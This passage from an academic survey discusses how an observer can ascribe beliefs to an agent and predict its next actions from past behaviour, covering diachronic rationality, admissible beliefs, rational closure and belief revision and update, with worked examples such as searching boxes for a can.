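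Hedden's explanation therefore works only if there is exactly one rational response to the evidence. If several were permissible and nothing linked one moment to the next, an agent could go from {A, B, C} to {C} after one empty box without being irrational. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, adds that even a single correct response would not guarantee stability. If Frank's evidence includes his own beliefs, it changes whenever they do. If it includes only his present experience, it is too limited to support much.

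An observer who uses local states can partly solve this problem, because a whim cannot change the agent's record of the boxes it has opened.

#### Rules for reasoning

Podgorski's main objection is that Hedden repeats Zeno's mistake about the arrow. A flying arrow moves, even though it doesn't move at any single instant. Similarly, an agent's state at each moment might settle what it ought to believe at that moment, while some requirements apply only to stretches of time. For Podgorski, these requirements govern processes such as reasoning. *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Hlobil, 2015) also appeals to norms for reasoning, and *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a norm of filling in the details of partial plans.

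In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie breaks every promise except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. She promises on the thirteenth to come to a party, and the host starts to form a belief about whether she will. The host forgets the date just as the belief is complete. The host's remaining evidence suggests that Minnie won't come, but Podgorski thinks it was rational to conclude that she will. An observer who looked only at what the host remembered at that moment would ascribe the wrong belief. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to include unfinished reasoning in the local state.

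Podgorski's view doesn't support admissibility as a rule of rationality either. Lightning strikes could rearrange someone's beliefs just as conditionalization requires, and Podgorski doesn't count that as reasoning well. Admissibility has the same limitation, because it concerns only the series of beliefs, not what causes one to follow another.

#### What an observer needs

Admissibility is part of a description, not advice to the agent, so an observer can use it without taking a side. The observer checks whether the agent's behaviour fits the description, and this test can separate cases that look alike. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) describes two game shows in which a contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then takes the other box, losing the voucher. In one show, the contestant knows that the boxes contain a beach holiday and a ski holiday,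 and simply comes to prefer skiing. In the other, the contestant knows which holiday they want, but only finds out which box it is in after placing the voucher.

Doody thinks the first contestant seems irrational because they could have hidden their change of heart by taking the box with the voucher. An observer who holds the contestants' utilities fixed can distinguish them more simply. The observer can explain the second contestant's behaviour by supposing that they expected to find the holiday in the box with the voucher and were wrong. But the first contestant learned nothing about the boxes, so no belief about the boxes can explain both moves.

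The dispute matters more when an observer has to choose between the two cuts, because the whole-protocol cut treats the agent at the start as if it were choosing for its later selves. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that an agent can sometimes bind its later self, but that merely intending to act later doesn't do so. If an agent uses averages and has admissible beliefs, whether it can bind itself makes no difference until it reaches a revision state, because its later selves will agree with the plan. An agent that averages the worst half of the outcomes may abandon its plan as soon as it learns something, so the observer needs to know whether it can bind itself to the plan.

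The observer also decides what to count as one agent. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, argues that there are far more agents than we usually notice, and that our purposes determine which are worth attending to. A and then C could have been opened by one searcher with the ranking AC > B, or by two short-lived searchers, one that believed {A, B, C} and one that believed {C}. Both descriptions fit the two moves, but the beliefs held at the start help to explain why C came second only if there was one searcher.

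## Predicting the next action from a model of past behaviour

Brafman and Tennenholtz predict an agent's next action in three steps. The observer ascribes beliefs to the agent that explain its past actions, updates those beliefs with what the agent has since observed, and predicts the action that looks best given the updated beliefs.

An example is the robot that can recognise a can from two metres away and whose utility is 30 minus the distance it travels. Position A is about 11 metres from the start, and B is about 4 metres from A. Suppose that the robot finds A and B plausible positions for the can, and considers going to A first and then to B if necessary. It would travel 11 metres if the can is in A and 15 if it is in B, so this protocol has the perceived outcome (19, 15).

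The robot has better options. Suppose B is 10 metres straight ahead and A is 4 metres to the left of B, which fits these distances. The point halfway between them is 10.2 metres from the start and 2 metres from each position, so from there the robot can see which one holds the can. Heading for that point has the perceived outcome (17.8, 17.8), which is better than (19, 15) in both the worst case and the average. An observer who sees the robot steer between A and B therefore has reason to ascribe the belief {A, B}.

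Until the robot is close enough to see one of the positions, it learns nothing new, so the observer predicts that it will keep going in the same direction. If it then sees the can in B, its belief becomes {B}, and the observer predicts that it will turn right, towards B. If it finds that A and B are both empty, no positions are left in its belief {A, B}, but the observer can still predict the next move because C is the only possible position.

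### Why prediction needs a link between moments

An observer who only wants to explain the past can skip the updating step. Suppose the agent with the boxes opens B first and finds it empty. Its first move shows that its initial belief was {B} or {B, C}, and its next belief must be {A}, {C} or {A, C}. Whichever box it opens next, at least one of these beliefs will explain the choice, and the observer can wait to see the choice before picking a belief.

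To predict the agent's choice, an observer must first pick which belief to attribute to it. An agent that believes {A} or {A, C} will open A, and one that believes {C} will open C. If the agent's beliefs at the two moments are unrelated, its first move gives the observer no reason to expect one of these beliefs over another.

Suppose instead that the agent's beliefs are admissible, so it keeps every plausible world that its new information allows. If it started with {B, C}, it must now believe {C}. An observer who ascribes the most general belief therefore predicts that the agent will open C, although A costs only a third as much. Someone who knew that B was empty, but had not seen the agent choose to open it, would have no reason to expect the agent to open C.

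A link between moments is not enough if the observer can choose the agent's utilities as well as its beliefs. *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (Zambrano, 2004) shows that such an observer can explain any sequence of actions, even with utilities that never change. Suppose the observer records whether a person takes an umbrella each day, and assumes that taking it is worth 1 in the rain, leaving it at home is worth 1 in the sun, and anything else is worth 0. The observer can then explain any record by saying that the person thought rain had a 75% chance on the days they took the umbrella and a 25% chance on the days they didn't.

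These forecasts can even be consistent with one another, since a person could reach all of them by starting with suitable beliefs about the whole sequence of days and updating in the standard Bayesian way. But the observer has to fit each forecast to the action it explains. The observer therefore cannot write down tomorrow's forecast until the person has left the house, which is too late to predict what the person will do.

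### Models that agree about the past but not the future

The observer can predict the wrong action even with a rule that links the two moments. If the agent opens A and finds it empty, four starting beliefs fit what it has done equally well. If it started with {A, B} or {A, B, C}, it goes to B next. If it started with {A, C}, it goes to C. If it started with {A}, it is left in a revision state, and the observer can't predict what it will do.

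An observer who uses the most general belief, {A, B, C}, predicts B. If the agent started with {A, C}, the prediction is wrong, although the model fitted all the evidence and the observer updated it correctly. Choosing the most general belief is therefore not a cautious way to predict. It also makes an assumption, that the agent has not ruled out B, and here the whole prediction depends on it.

Counting the models that predict an action doesn't show how likely that action is. Of the six rankings that lead the agent to open A first, four lead it to B next and two lead it to C. An observer who considered all six equally likely would expect B two-thirds of the time, but nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that they are.

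A first move can also reveal a lot about the agent's present belief and nothing about its next action:

| First box | Beliefs that explain it | Prediction from the most general belief if the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B, C} | B |
| B | {B}, {B, C} | C |
| C | {C} | None |

If the agent opens C first, the observer learns exactly what the agent believed. But if C is empty, the agent no longer holds that belief, and its first move doesn't help the observer predict whether it will open A or B next.

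A more cautious observer could predict only what all the models agree on. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Once the agent with the boxes finds A empty, it is weakly predictable, because it won't reopen A. It becomes strongly predictable only when one box is left.

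Lang also lets the observer predict a set of actions, which depends on how rational the agent is and whether it reconsiders its plans. In one example, an agent wants to get from A to E in a small network. The shortest route goes through C, but the agent goes to F. The table below shows where the observer expects it to go next:

| What the agent avoids | If it sticks to its plan | If it may reconsider |
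|---|---|---|
| Any route longer than necessary | No prediction | Back to A |
| Only routes with redundant moves | H | H or back to A |

The model gives no prediction in the first case because no shortest route begins with F, so the observer knows that something is wrong with the model before the agent moves again. Lang suggests assuming that the agent sticks to its plan and, if this gives no prediction, assuming instead that it reconsiders.

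Lang also proves that, for a fixed way of planning, a stricter standard of rationality of this kind never adds actions to the predicted set. A prediction may therefore be precise more because of the observer's assumptions than because of anything the agent has done.

### Finding out why a prediction failed

Suppose the observer ascribes {A, B, C} to the agent, predicts that it will open B second, and then sees it open C. Changed payoffs or goals could explain this. If the observer has those right, the agent may have started with {A, C}. It may have started with {A}, found that it was wrong, and then settled on C. It may have started with {A, B, C} and unexpectedly glimpsed the inside of B. Or it may have dropped B from {A, B, C} for no reason, which would make its beliefs inadmissible.

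The agent opens A and then C in all four cases, so the observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. One source is a choice the agent makes before it opens anything. Suppose someone offers to tell it whether the can is in B, for a fee of 0.25, and makes a separate offer about C. After the agent answers, a lottery determines whether one of the offers goes ahead. The agent has a reason to answer honestly because either offer might go ahead, but usually neither does, and its search continues as before.

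An agent that believes {A, C} expects to pay 2.5 on average without a tip, because it will pay 1 if the can is in A and 4 if it is in C. If it knew whether the can was in C, it would pay 1 or 3, an average of 2. A tip about C is therefore worth 0.5 to this agent. A tip about B is worth nothing, because the agent is already sure that the can isn't there. The same calculation for the other beliefs gives these values:

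| Beliefs at the start | Value of a tip about B | Value of a tip about C |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0.5 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 |

An observer can distinguish all four beliefs from the agent's two answers. Zambrano credits Epstein with the general point that an observer can refute expected utility theory only by seeing choices from at least two sets of options while the agent's beliefs stay the same.

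The observer can also check where the can turns out to be. If someone hid it in a box at random, then once A is empty, it is equally likely to be in B or C. An agent that opens C on a hunch will find it there half the time, but one that has seen that B is empty will always find it. Over repeated searches, the two kinds of evidence separate the four explanations:

| Why the agent opened C | Buys the tip about B? | Buys the tip about C? | How often the can is in C |
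|---|---|---|---|
| It started with {A, C} | No | Yes | Half the time |
| It started with {A}, then settled on C | No | No | Half the time |
| It saw that B was empty | Yes | Yes | Always |
| It dropped B for no reason | Yes | Yes | Half the time |

#### Several models fit

If the observer chose the wrong model, the error will be systematic. An agent that starts every search with {A, C} will open C second whenever A is empty, and an observer who switches to {A, C} after the first wrong prediction will stop making the mistake. To choose correctly from the start, the observer needs to see a decision for which the models predict different actions. The first such decision in a single search is the one the observer wanted to predict, so the evidence has to come from outside that search.

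Predicting an agent's next action can take a lot of evidence. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an additional drug holds patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. Of the patients in the record, 40% already had that blood pressure. The second treatment succeeded for all of them and the first for half, but the record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond at that level. The system could therefore believe that the first treatment would succeed for 20% to 80% of all patients, and the second for 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

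If 90% of the patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 45–55% and 90–100%. The observer could then predict that the system would choose the second treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching a system in several environments can narrow the ranges further. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, no record of its behaviour lets an observer rule out any decision.

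#### The ascribed beliefs have run out

An observer can often recognise a revision state before the agent acts, because the agent's information has ruled out everything the observer thought the agent found plausible. In the data, prediction errors will cluster just after these states, and agents that have behaved identically until then will start to behave differently.

Ascribing the most general belief can hide such a state, because the more worlds a belief allows, the longer it takes to rule them all out. If an agent was sure that the can was in A, it has to form a new belief when it finds that the can isn't there, but an observer who ascribed {A, B, C} to it will think that it is carrying on as before.

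The agent's next action shows what it now believes. If it opens C first, finds it empty and then opens B, its new belief must be {B}, because an agent that still thought the can might be in A would have opened A. The observer now knows the whole ranking: C, then B, then A. Knowing the ranking doesn't help predict the rest of this search, because only A is left, but it will help predict the next search if the agent starts with the same ranking.

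#### The observer doesn't know what the agent saw

To update the agent's beliefs, the observer has to know what the agent has observed, and Lang makes this assumption explicitly. If the agent has seen more than the observer realises, its choices will look strange but succeed more often than guesses would. Suppose it opens C instead of B in five separate searches and finds the can every time. If it were guessing, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. The observer can test whether the agent has been glimpsing the inside of B by covering the boxes. If the agent then opens B as predicted, the glimpses explain its earlier choices.

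An agent can also miss something that the observer thinks it saw. Opening A twice in a row may be sensible if the agent was looking away the first time, although no belief could otherwise explain it.

*AutoToM* (2025), a system for inferring mental states, handles this problem by telling a language model to assume that a character didn't notice a change unless the story clearly says so. The character therefore keeps their old belief. This avoids giving characters knowledge they don't have, but it will cause mistakes whenever a character notices a change and the story doesn't say so.

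Milch and Koller, in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, instead also infer what the agent saw. For a fact that the agent may have observed, they add one variable for whether the agent observed it and another for what the agent saw. The second variable takes the value "unknown" if the agent saw nothing.

In one example, the United States doesn't know whether Iraq has tested an anthrax vaccine that American troops are receiving. The US initially thinks the vaccine has an 80% chance of working. But it would be irrational for Iraq to buy anthrax unless it had seen that the vaccine was ineffective, or to start developing a missile to carry anthrax without having bought any. A fire at an old Iraqi weapons plant is strong evidence that Iraq has started work on the missile, so it makes the US less confident that the vaccine works.

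An observer can therefore use an agent's action to infer what the agent saw, and from that what the world is like. If the observer is sure that the agent started with {A, B, C} and never acts on hunches, then once the agent decides to open C, the observer can conclude that the can is there, even before the box is open. The observer cannot draw this conclusion if the agent might have started with {A, C}.

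An observer may also not know how much an agent can see. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network that learns to predict agents with different fields of view. The network could easily identify agents that were blind or saw only a 3 × 3 area, but it hardly distinguished a 7 × 7 field of view from a 9 × 9 one, either because the agents' past behaviour differed too little or because telling them apart would barely have improved its predictions. Beliefs that didn't immediately affect behaviour were also hard to extract, so the researchers trained the agents to report their beliefs and trained the network to predict the reports. Reports can add evidence that an agent's moves don't contain, if the reports match the beliefs it acts on.

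#### The update rule is wrong

The hardest error to establish is a wrong assumption about how the agent changes its beliefs. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, considers an observer who knows exactly what a large population of identical agents believed before and after receiving some signals, but doesn't know what the signals were. Even this observer can almost never show that the agents broke Bayes' rule.

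In Molavi's example, every agent starts out 50% confident that something is true. Later, a quarter of them are 80% confident and the rest are certain. This looks irrational, because an agent that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to become more confident on average. But the agents may have thought that there were three possible signals, with these probabilities:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
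|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| False | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Signal 1 raises an agent's confidence in the claim to $0.25/0.3125 = 80\%$, and signal 2 raises it to 100%. The agent thought there was a 43.75% chance of signal 3, which would have convinced it that the claim was false. If signal 3 never occurs, the agent is wrong about how the signals arise, but it still updates correctly. Almost any way of changing beliefs can be described as Bayesian in this way. The exception is giving some probability to a possibility the agent had ruled out, and even this is allowed after a signal that the agent thought had no chance of occurring.

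The same ambiguity affects the agent with the boxes. Suppose it refuses the tip about B and accepts the one about C, which shows that it believes {A, C}. It then finds A empty and opens B. The agent may have broken the rule by reconsidering a location it had ruled out, or it may have glimpsed that C was empty, which would leave B as the only possibility.

The observer therefore has to control what the agent can see before concluding that the update rule is at fault. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion about laboratory studies. If nothing limits what the subjects might think is going on, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that suggests overconfidence or excessive attachment to old beliefs. Experimenters can make updating testable by generating the information during the experiment.

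As Molavi explains, an agent that knows which signals are possible must start with a belief that is a weighted average of the beliefs those signals would lead to. If the agents in the example above had known that only signals 1 and 2 were possible, their starting belief of 50% would have violated this rule, because no weighted average of 80% and 100% is 50%.

Records from many agents are subject to the same limitation. In de Oliveira and Lamba's example of the two technologies, waiting multiplies a firm's payoff by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is at least 0.8, the share of firms that wait and then choose one particular technology cannot rationally exceed

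$$3 - \frac{2}{\delta},$$

which is 50% when $\delta$ is 0.8 and about 78% when it is 0.9. This limit assumes that the firms are right about how likely each signal is. If they all thought the technologies equally likely to be right and expected to learn the truth, but then all received the same misleading news, every firm could wait and choose the same technology.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes a way to infer how an agent's beliefs change that does not require assuming Bayesian updating. The observer sees the agent's actions and the circumstances of each action, but not the rewards the agent learned from. By Molavi's argument, the observer usually cannot tell from the resulting history of beliefs whether the agent updated badly or misunderstood its evidence. An observer who only wants to predict the next action may not need to know, as long as the agent keeps receiving the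 same kind of information and responding to it in the same way.

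## Reducing the problem to one initial state

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer infers beliefs at one moment and carries them forward. An observer can also work backwards, by treating everything the agent later believes as evidence about its initial state. Booth and Nittka developed this approach in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations* (2005), for an observer who knows what information an agent has received and some of what it then believed. In *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs* (2008), they extended it to include things the agent did not believe.

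This observer learns about beliefs from what the agent says, so it doesn't need to know the agent's utilities or decision criterion. This is useful in conversations between people and machines. If a user responds to an explanation by asking whether something is true, the machine can infer that the user believes neither that it is true nor that it is false. It is also useful in court cases, where guilt may depend on who knew what, and when.

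### How the agent forms its beliefs

Booth and Nittka describe an agent's state as a pair $[\rho, c]$, where $\rho$ is a list of sentences, with the most recent last, and $c$ is the agent's *core belief*, which it never gives up. To work out what it believes, the agent starts with $c$ and reads the list backwards, adding each sentence that is consistent with what it has collected so far and skipping the rest. The agent believes the result, $f(\rho, c)$, and everything that follows from it. It adds each new input to the end of the list.

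*A Method for Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs from Observations* (Nittka and Booth, 2008) gives an example in which the core belief is $\neg p$ and the inputs are $q$, then $q \to p$, then $p$. Suppose $p$ means that the museum is open and $q$ means that its flag is up. The agent is certain that the museum is closed. It hears that the flag is up and believes it. It then hears that if the flag is up, the museum is open, so it concludes that the flag is down. When it hears that the museum is open, it ignores this input.

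### Turning later beliefs into initial ones

The pair $(p, q)$ denotes the observation that the agent hears $p$ and then believes $q$. Booth and Nittka consider an agent that produces the observation $(p, q)$ and then $(q, r)$. For example, it hears that a train is late ($p$) and believes that a meeting will start late ($q$). It then hears that the meeting will start late and believes that lunch will be late ($r$).

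The initial state $[(p \to q), r]$ explains both observations. After hearing $p$, the agent collects $r$, then $p$, then $p \to q$, so it believes $p \wedge q \wedge r$, which includes $q$. When it then hears $q$, it collects $r$, $q$, $p$ and $p \to q$, which gives the same beliefs, including $r$. The state $[(p \to q), \top]$, where $\top$ is a sentence that is always true, does not explain both observations, because an agent in this state has no real core belief and nothing it hears leads it to believe $r$.

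The two observations describe the agent in different states, because hearing $p$ changes its list. But an observer can translate both into facts about its initial state. Since the agent reads its list backwards, it deals with its core belief and all the observed inputs before it reaches anything in the original $\rho$. By then it has combined them into one sentence, and the rest of the calculation depends only on that sentence. A sequence of inputs therefore has the same effect on the agent's beliefs as a single input:

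$$\text{Bel}\big([\rho,c] * \varphi_1 * \cdots * \varphi_i\big) = \text{Bel}\big([\rho,c] * f(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i,c)\big).$$

Here $\text{Bel}$ gives the agent's beliefs in a state, and $*$ adds an input. The combined sentence already includes the core belief, so it doesn't matter that the agent puts the core belief first again when it processes the single input.

If the agent believes $\theta$ after hearing $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_i$, the observer can therefore say that the agent was disposed from the start to believe $\theta$ on learning $f(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i,c)$. This disposition is a *conditional belief*, written $f(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i,c) \Rightarrow \theta$. For an agent with no real core belief, the observations about the train become $p \Rightarrow q$ and $p \wedge q \Rightarrow r$.

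Booth and Nittka translate every observation into the initial state because an agent's conditional beliefs generally change each time it receives an input. If the observer left each observation at its own moment, it would know very little about each of several sets of conditional beliefs. The translation combines the observations into much more information about one set, and a complete description of that set would let the observer calculate what the agent would believe after any sequence of inputs.

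In the train example, the agent already believed that the meeting would start late when it heard this, so the second input cannot have changed its beliefs. The observer can therefore infer that the agent must have expected a late lunch as soon as it heard about the train, although nobody recorded that belief at the time.

### Rational closure

A few conditional beliefs are compatible with infinitely many initial states. To choose one, Booth and Nittka use *rational closure*, a method that Lehmann and Magidor developed for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. It assumes each possible world is as plausible as the known conditional beliefs allow.

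Suppose the agent hears that an animal is a bird, and believes that it can fly. It then hears that the animal is a penguin, and believes that it can't. The observer starts with two conditional beliefs, "bird $\Rightarrow$ flies" and "bird and penguin $\Rightarrow$ doesn't fly", and proceeds as follows:

1. Turn each conditional belief into an ordinary if-then statement. Together, the two statements imply that the animal is not both a bird and a penguin, since otherwise it would both fly and not fly.
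2. Set aside every conditional belief whose first part the statements rule out. Here, this is the one about penguins, which is called *exceptional*.
3. Repeat the process using only the exceptional beliefs. On its own, the statement about penguins doesn't rule out penguins, so nothing is exceptional any more and the process ends.

The statements from each round go into $\rho$, with those from the first round at the end, where the agent will read them first. They rank the possibilities like this:

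| What the animal could be | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| Not a bird, or a flying bird that isn't a penguin | Highest |
| A flightless bird, whether or not it is a penguin | Lower |
| A bird that is a flying penguin | Lowest |

This ranking is the same kind as the one behind admissible beliefs, but the observer got it from what the agent said. It implies that when the agent first heard that the animal was a bird, the agent believed that the animal wasn't a penguin. Otherwise, the news that it was a penguin would have been consistent with everything the agent believed, and the agent would have gone on believing that the animal could fly.

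The observer can also learn from what the agent doesn't believe. Suppose that after hearing about the penguin, the agent has no idea whether the animal can fly. The observer then knows that the agent does not have the conditional belief "bird and penguin $\Rightarrow$ flies". The statement "if it's a bird, it flies" would give the agent this belief, so the observer adds "it is not both a bird and a penguin" to the first round. This makes all penguins less plausible, so the agent can learn that the animal is a penguin without concluding that it flies.

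The method also works for the agent with the boxes. Suppose its core belief is that the can is in exactly one of A, B and C, and that when it hears the can isn't in A, it says the can must be in C. Rational closure then ranks A and C as equally plausible and B as less plausible. The observer reached the same ranking earlier by watching the agent open A and then C, but that required knowing the cost of opening each box.

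### Choosing the core belief

For a fixed core belief, the explanation from rational closure attributes as few beliefs as possible to the agent before the first input. Among explanations that agree about those beliefs, it attributes the fewest after the first input, and so on. Among those that agree about the whole observed period, it predicts the fewest beliefs after any further input. Brafman and Tennenholtz's most general belief assignment serves the same purpose.

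The observer also has to find the core belief to combine the inputs. It starts with $\top$ and adds to it only when necessary. Suppose the agent hears that a suspect was in Paris at noon ($p$), and believes that the suspect is innocent ($r$). It then hears that the suspect was in Rome at noon ($q$), and believes that the suspect wasn't in Paris ($\neg p$). An agent without a core belief would accept both reports, because $p$ and $q$ are logically consistent. The second observation would then become $p \wedge q \Rightarrow \neg p$, which no consistent agent could satisfy.

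This conditional belief remains exceptional however many times the observer repeats the process, so the observer adds the leftover statement, $p \to \neg q$, to the core belief and starts again. With the new core belief, the agent drops the report about Paris when it hears about Rome, and the explanation works. Booth and Nittka call the final result the *rational explanation*. Finding it can take a long time because the number of core beliefs to try may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

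If any core belief works, there is a weakest one, because whenever two core beliefs work, so does the belief that at least one of them is true. If an observer who chooses the weakest predicts that the agent will reject an input, the agent must reject it, provided that the observer has the right inputs and the right account of how the agent revises its beliefs. Learning what happened before or after the observed period can't overturn this prediction.

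For the agent that heard about the train, the rational explanation is $[(p \to (q \wedge r)), \top]$, not $[(p \to q), r]$. Both explain everything the agent believed, but if the agent next hears that lunch will be on time, it will accept this under the first explanation and reject it under the second.

### What the observer can get wrong

Some observations have no explanation in this framework. The simplest example is an agent that hears $p$ and then believes neither $p$ nor $\neg p$. If $p$ is consistent with the agent's core belief, the agent has to accept $p$. If $p$ is inconsistent with it, the core belief implies $\neg p$, so the agent believes $\neg p$. But people often suspend judgement about claims from sources they don't trust. In such a case, the observer should question the framework before the agent's rationality.

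#### Missing inputs

The original method also assumes that the observer knows every input, which Booth and Nittka admit is a strong assumption. Suppose the agent hears $p$ and believes $q$, then hears $p$ again and believes $\neg q$. Repeating $p$ can't change its beliefs, so no initial state explains both beliefs if the observer has seen every input. But if the agent heard $p \to \neg q$ in between, the initial state $[(p \to q), \top]$ explains both.

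Nittka and Booth extended the method to cases where some inputs are missing from the record. The observer represents each missing input by a new variable that could stand for anything. If inputs may be missing at any point, the observer only has to assume one between each pair of recorded inputs, because one sentence can have the same effect as several. The observer then learns less about the core belief. For example, if someone might have told the agent that the suspect wasn't in Paris before it heard about Rome, the observer need not suppose that the agent considered the two reports incompatible.

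The same technique can handle statements the observer doesn't understand. Suppose the agent hears $p$, says something in an unfamiliar language, then hears $q$ and no longer believes what it said. The observer can conclude that the agent believed $\neg q$ after hearing $p$, because otherwise the agent would have added $q$ to its beliefs without giving anything up.

#### Stubborn agents

Even when the observer knows every input, the rational explanation can be badly wrong. In one of Nittka and Booth's examples, an agent believes $p$ at the start. It hears $\neg p$, but nobody records its response. It then hears that $r$ is true exactly when $p$ is false, and believes that at least one of $r$ and $p$ is true. According to the rational explanation, the agent accepted $\neg p$ and now believes $r$. But if $p$ is its core belief, it ignored $\neg p$ and now believes $\neg r$.

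Nittka and Booth call a conclusion *safe* if every explanation supports it. To test whether the agent must have believed something, the observer adds to the record that the agent did not believe it. If no explanation fits the new record, the conclusion is safe. Very few conclusions are. Suppose the agent hears $p$, $q$ and $r$, and after each input it believes exactly what it has heard so far. Even if the observer is told all of these beliefs after each input, it can't tell whether $p$ is a core belief, so it can't predict whether the agent would accept $\neg p$.

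More than one sequence of inputs would help here. Nittka and Booth point out in a 2007 abstract that the method can find a single initial state that explains several sequences, such as those given to identical copies of a program. The observer could then tell one copy $p$ and another $\neg p$.

#### The wrong revision rule

All these conclusions assume that the agent trusts recent information more than old information. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, give an example where this matters. An agent believes $p$ and $q$, but is more confident of $q$. If it learns that they are not both true, it gives up $p$. Suppose instead that it first hears $p$, which it already believes, and then learns that they are not both true. Under Booth and Nittka's rule, $p$ is now more recent than $q$, so the agent gives up $q$. Under a rule that makes new beliefs depend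 only on current beliefs and the new information, hearing $p$ makes no difference, so the agent still gives up $p$.

The choice of rule also affects what the observer infers about the past. Suppose the agent hears $p$, learns that $p$ and $q$ are not both true, and keeps $p$. Under the second rule, the observer can infer that the agent was not more confident of $q$ at the start. But the observer can't infer this under Booth and Nittka's rule, because the agent would have kept $p$ either way.

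An agent may not follow the same rule each time. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) argues that none of the standard rules is best for every situation, and gives a way to calculate the result of a sequence that mixes them. An observer of such an agent would have to infer which rule it used for each input as well as its initial state. Under some rules, an agent's later beliefs may reveal nothing about its initial state. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) considers one called very radical revision, which rejects everything that contradicts the new information. Some sequences of these revisions produce the same final ranking whatever ranking the agent started with.

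Booth and Nittka's agent also notices every contradiction and draws every logical consequence, which no bounded reasoner can do.

### One prior over whole histories

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* (1997), Friedman and Halpern also derive an agent's beliefs at every moment from a single starting point, a *prior plausibility* over whole runs. A plausibility measure is like a probability measure, except that its values don't have to be numbers and some may not be comparable. The main requirement is that a set of runs is at least as plausible as any of its subsets. In the simplest case, the agent believes a statement if it is more plausible than its negation.

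When the agent learns something, it discards the runs that its information rules out and leaves the order of the others unchanged. If $C$ is the set of runs that remain, then for any sets of runs $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Pl}(A \mid C) \le \text{Pl}(B \mid C) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{Pl}(A \cap C) \le \text{Pl}(B \cap C).$$

This is a form of conditioning, but unlike the standard version, it can handle surprises to which an agent would have given probability zero. With plausibilities, the agent can believe that something is false and still order the runs in which it is true.

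If the agent has perfect recall and always knows what time it is, the observer can also calculate the agent's beliefs one step at a time. The observer takes the order from the previous moment, moves every run forward by one step, and removes the runs that the agent has just ruled out. This gives the same result as conditioning the original prior on everything the agent knows.

In one of Friedman and Halpern's examples, an agent tests a circuit to find faulty components. Its prior makes runs with fewer faults more plausible, so it initially believes that the circuit works. Suppose the tests then show that the fault must be in component 1, in component 3, or in both 2 and 7. The agent will believe that either 1 or 3 is faulty, since each requires only one fault. It will consider pairs of faults only if later tests rule out every explanation with just one fault.

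These beliefs are admissible, but this depends on the prior ranking all the runs. Friedman and Halpern also consider a prior that makes one set of faults more plausible than another only if the second contains all the faults in the first and more. Suppose the agent thinks that either component 1 or component 2 is faulty. A fault in 1 alone can't explain the results of a new test, but a fault in 2 alone can, and so can faults in 1 and 3 together. With the first prior, the agent concludes that 2 is faulty. With the second, it also considers it possible that 1 and 3 are both faulty, because this prior doesn't compare that pair with 2. Admissibility forbids this, because the agent has added a possibility even though one of its old ones survived.

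Assuming that an agent has some prior therefore rules out few ways its beliefs could change. Friedman and Halpern prove that an observer can account for the successive beliefs of almost any agent with perfect recall in this way, by adding runs to the model. The main condition is that the agent never reconsiders anything it has dismissed as completely impossible. Molavi similarly finds that almost any change of belief can be Bayesian. The observer still has to decide which prior to attribute to the agent, which Friedman and Halpern acknowledge is far from trivial.

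### When the world changes

Booth and Nittka assume that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. Researchers call this kind of belief change *revision*, and distinguish it from *update*, in which the agent learns that the world has changed. Suppose a database lists Table 7 in Office 1, and then receives the information that it is in Office 2. Under revision, the old entry was wrong, whereas under update it was right until someone moved the table.

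Friedman and Halpern show that belief revision and belief update both amount to conditioning on a prior over runs, and that the main difference is in the prior. In revision, the agent is certain that the facts it is reasoning about don't change. In update, the facts can change, but the agent considers runs more plausible if unusual changes happen as late as possible. If an agent using update puts a can in box B on Monday and finds the box empty on Friday, it will conclude that someone took the can since Thursday, even though it has no evidence about the day. A modeller who works with runs can choose a prior that treats all the days alike.

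Allowing for change can also explain behaviour that seemed irrational. Suppose the agent with the boxes opens A and then B, finds both empty, and opens A again instead of trying C. If the can never moves, no belief can explain this. But the agent may think that the can started in B and that someone moved it to A after the agent looked there. An observer can represent this belief by ranking that run as more plausible than any in which the can is in C. Brafman and Tennenholtz could also represent it by including the other person's plans in the initial world, so that a ranking of initial worlds becomes a ranking of histories.

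If the world changes, an agent's later beliefs also may not reveal its initial conditional beliefs. Suppose that at noon the agent believes that if the can is not in B, it is in C. At two o'clock, it finds B empty and concludes that someone has moved the can to A. This conclusion doesn't contradict its earlier conditional belief, which was about where the can was at noon. Friedman and Halpern prove that an agent's conditional beliefs match what it believes after learning something if the relevant facts don't change, the agent has perfect recall and a single prior, and the observer's description of the input captures everything the agent learned.

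The last condition can fail even in a world that stays the same. Friedman and Halpern imagine someone trekking in Nepal who sees that it is raining in Boston. The trekker learns about the weather and may also learn that cable television is available in Nepal. An observer who recorded only the weather report could not explain the second belief.

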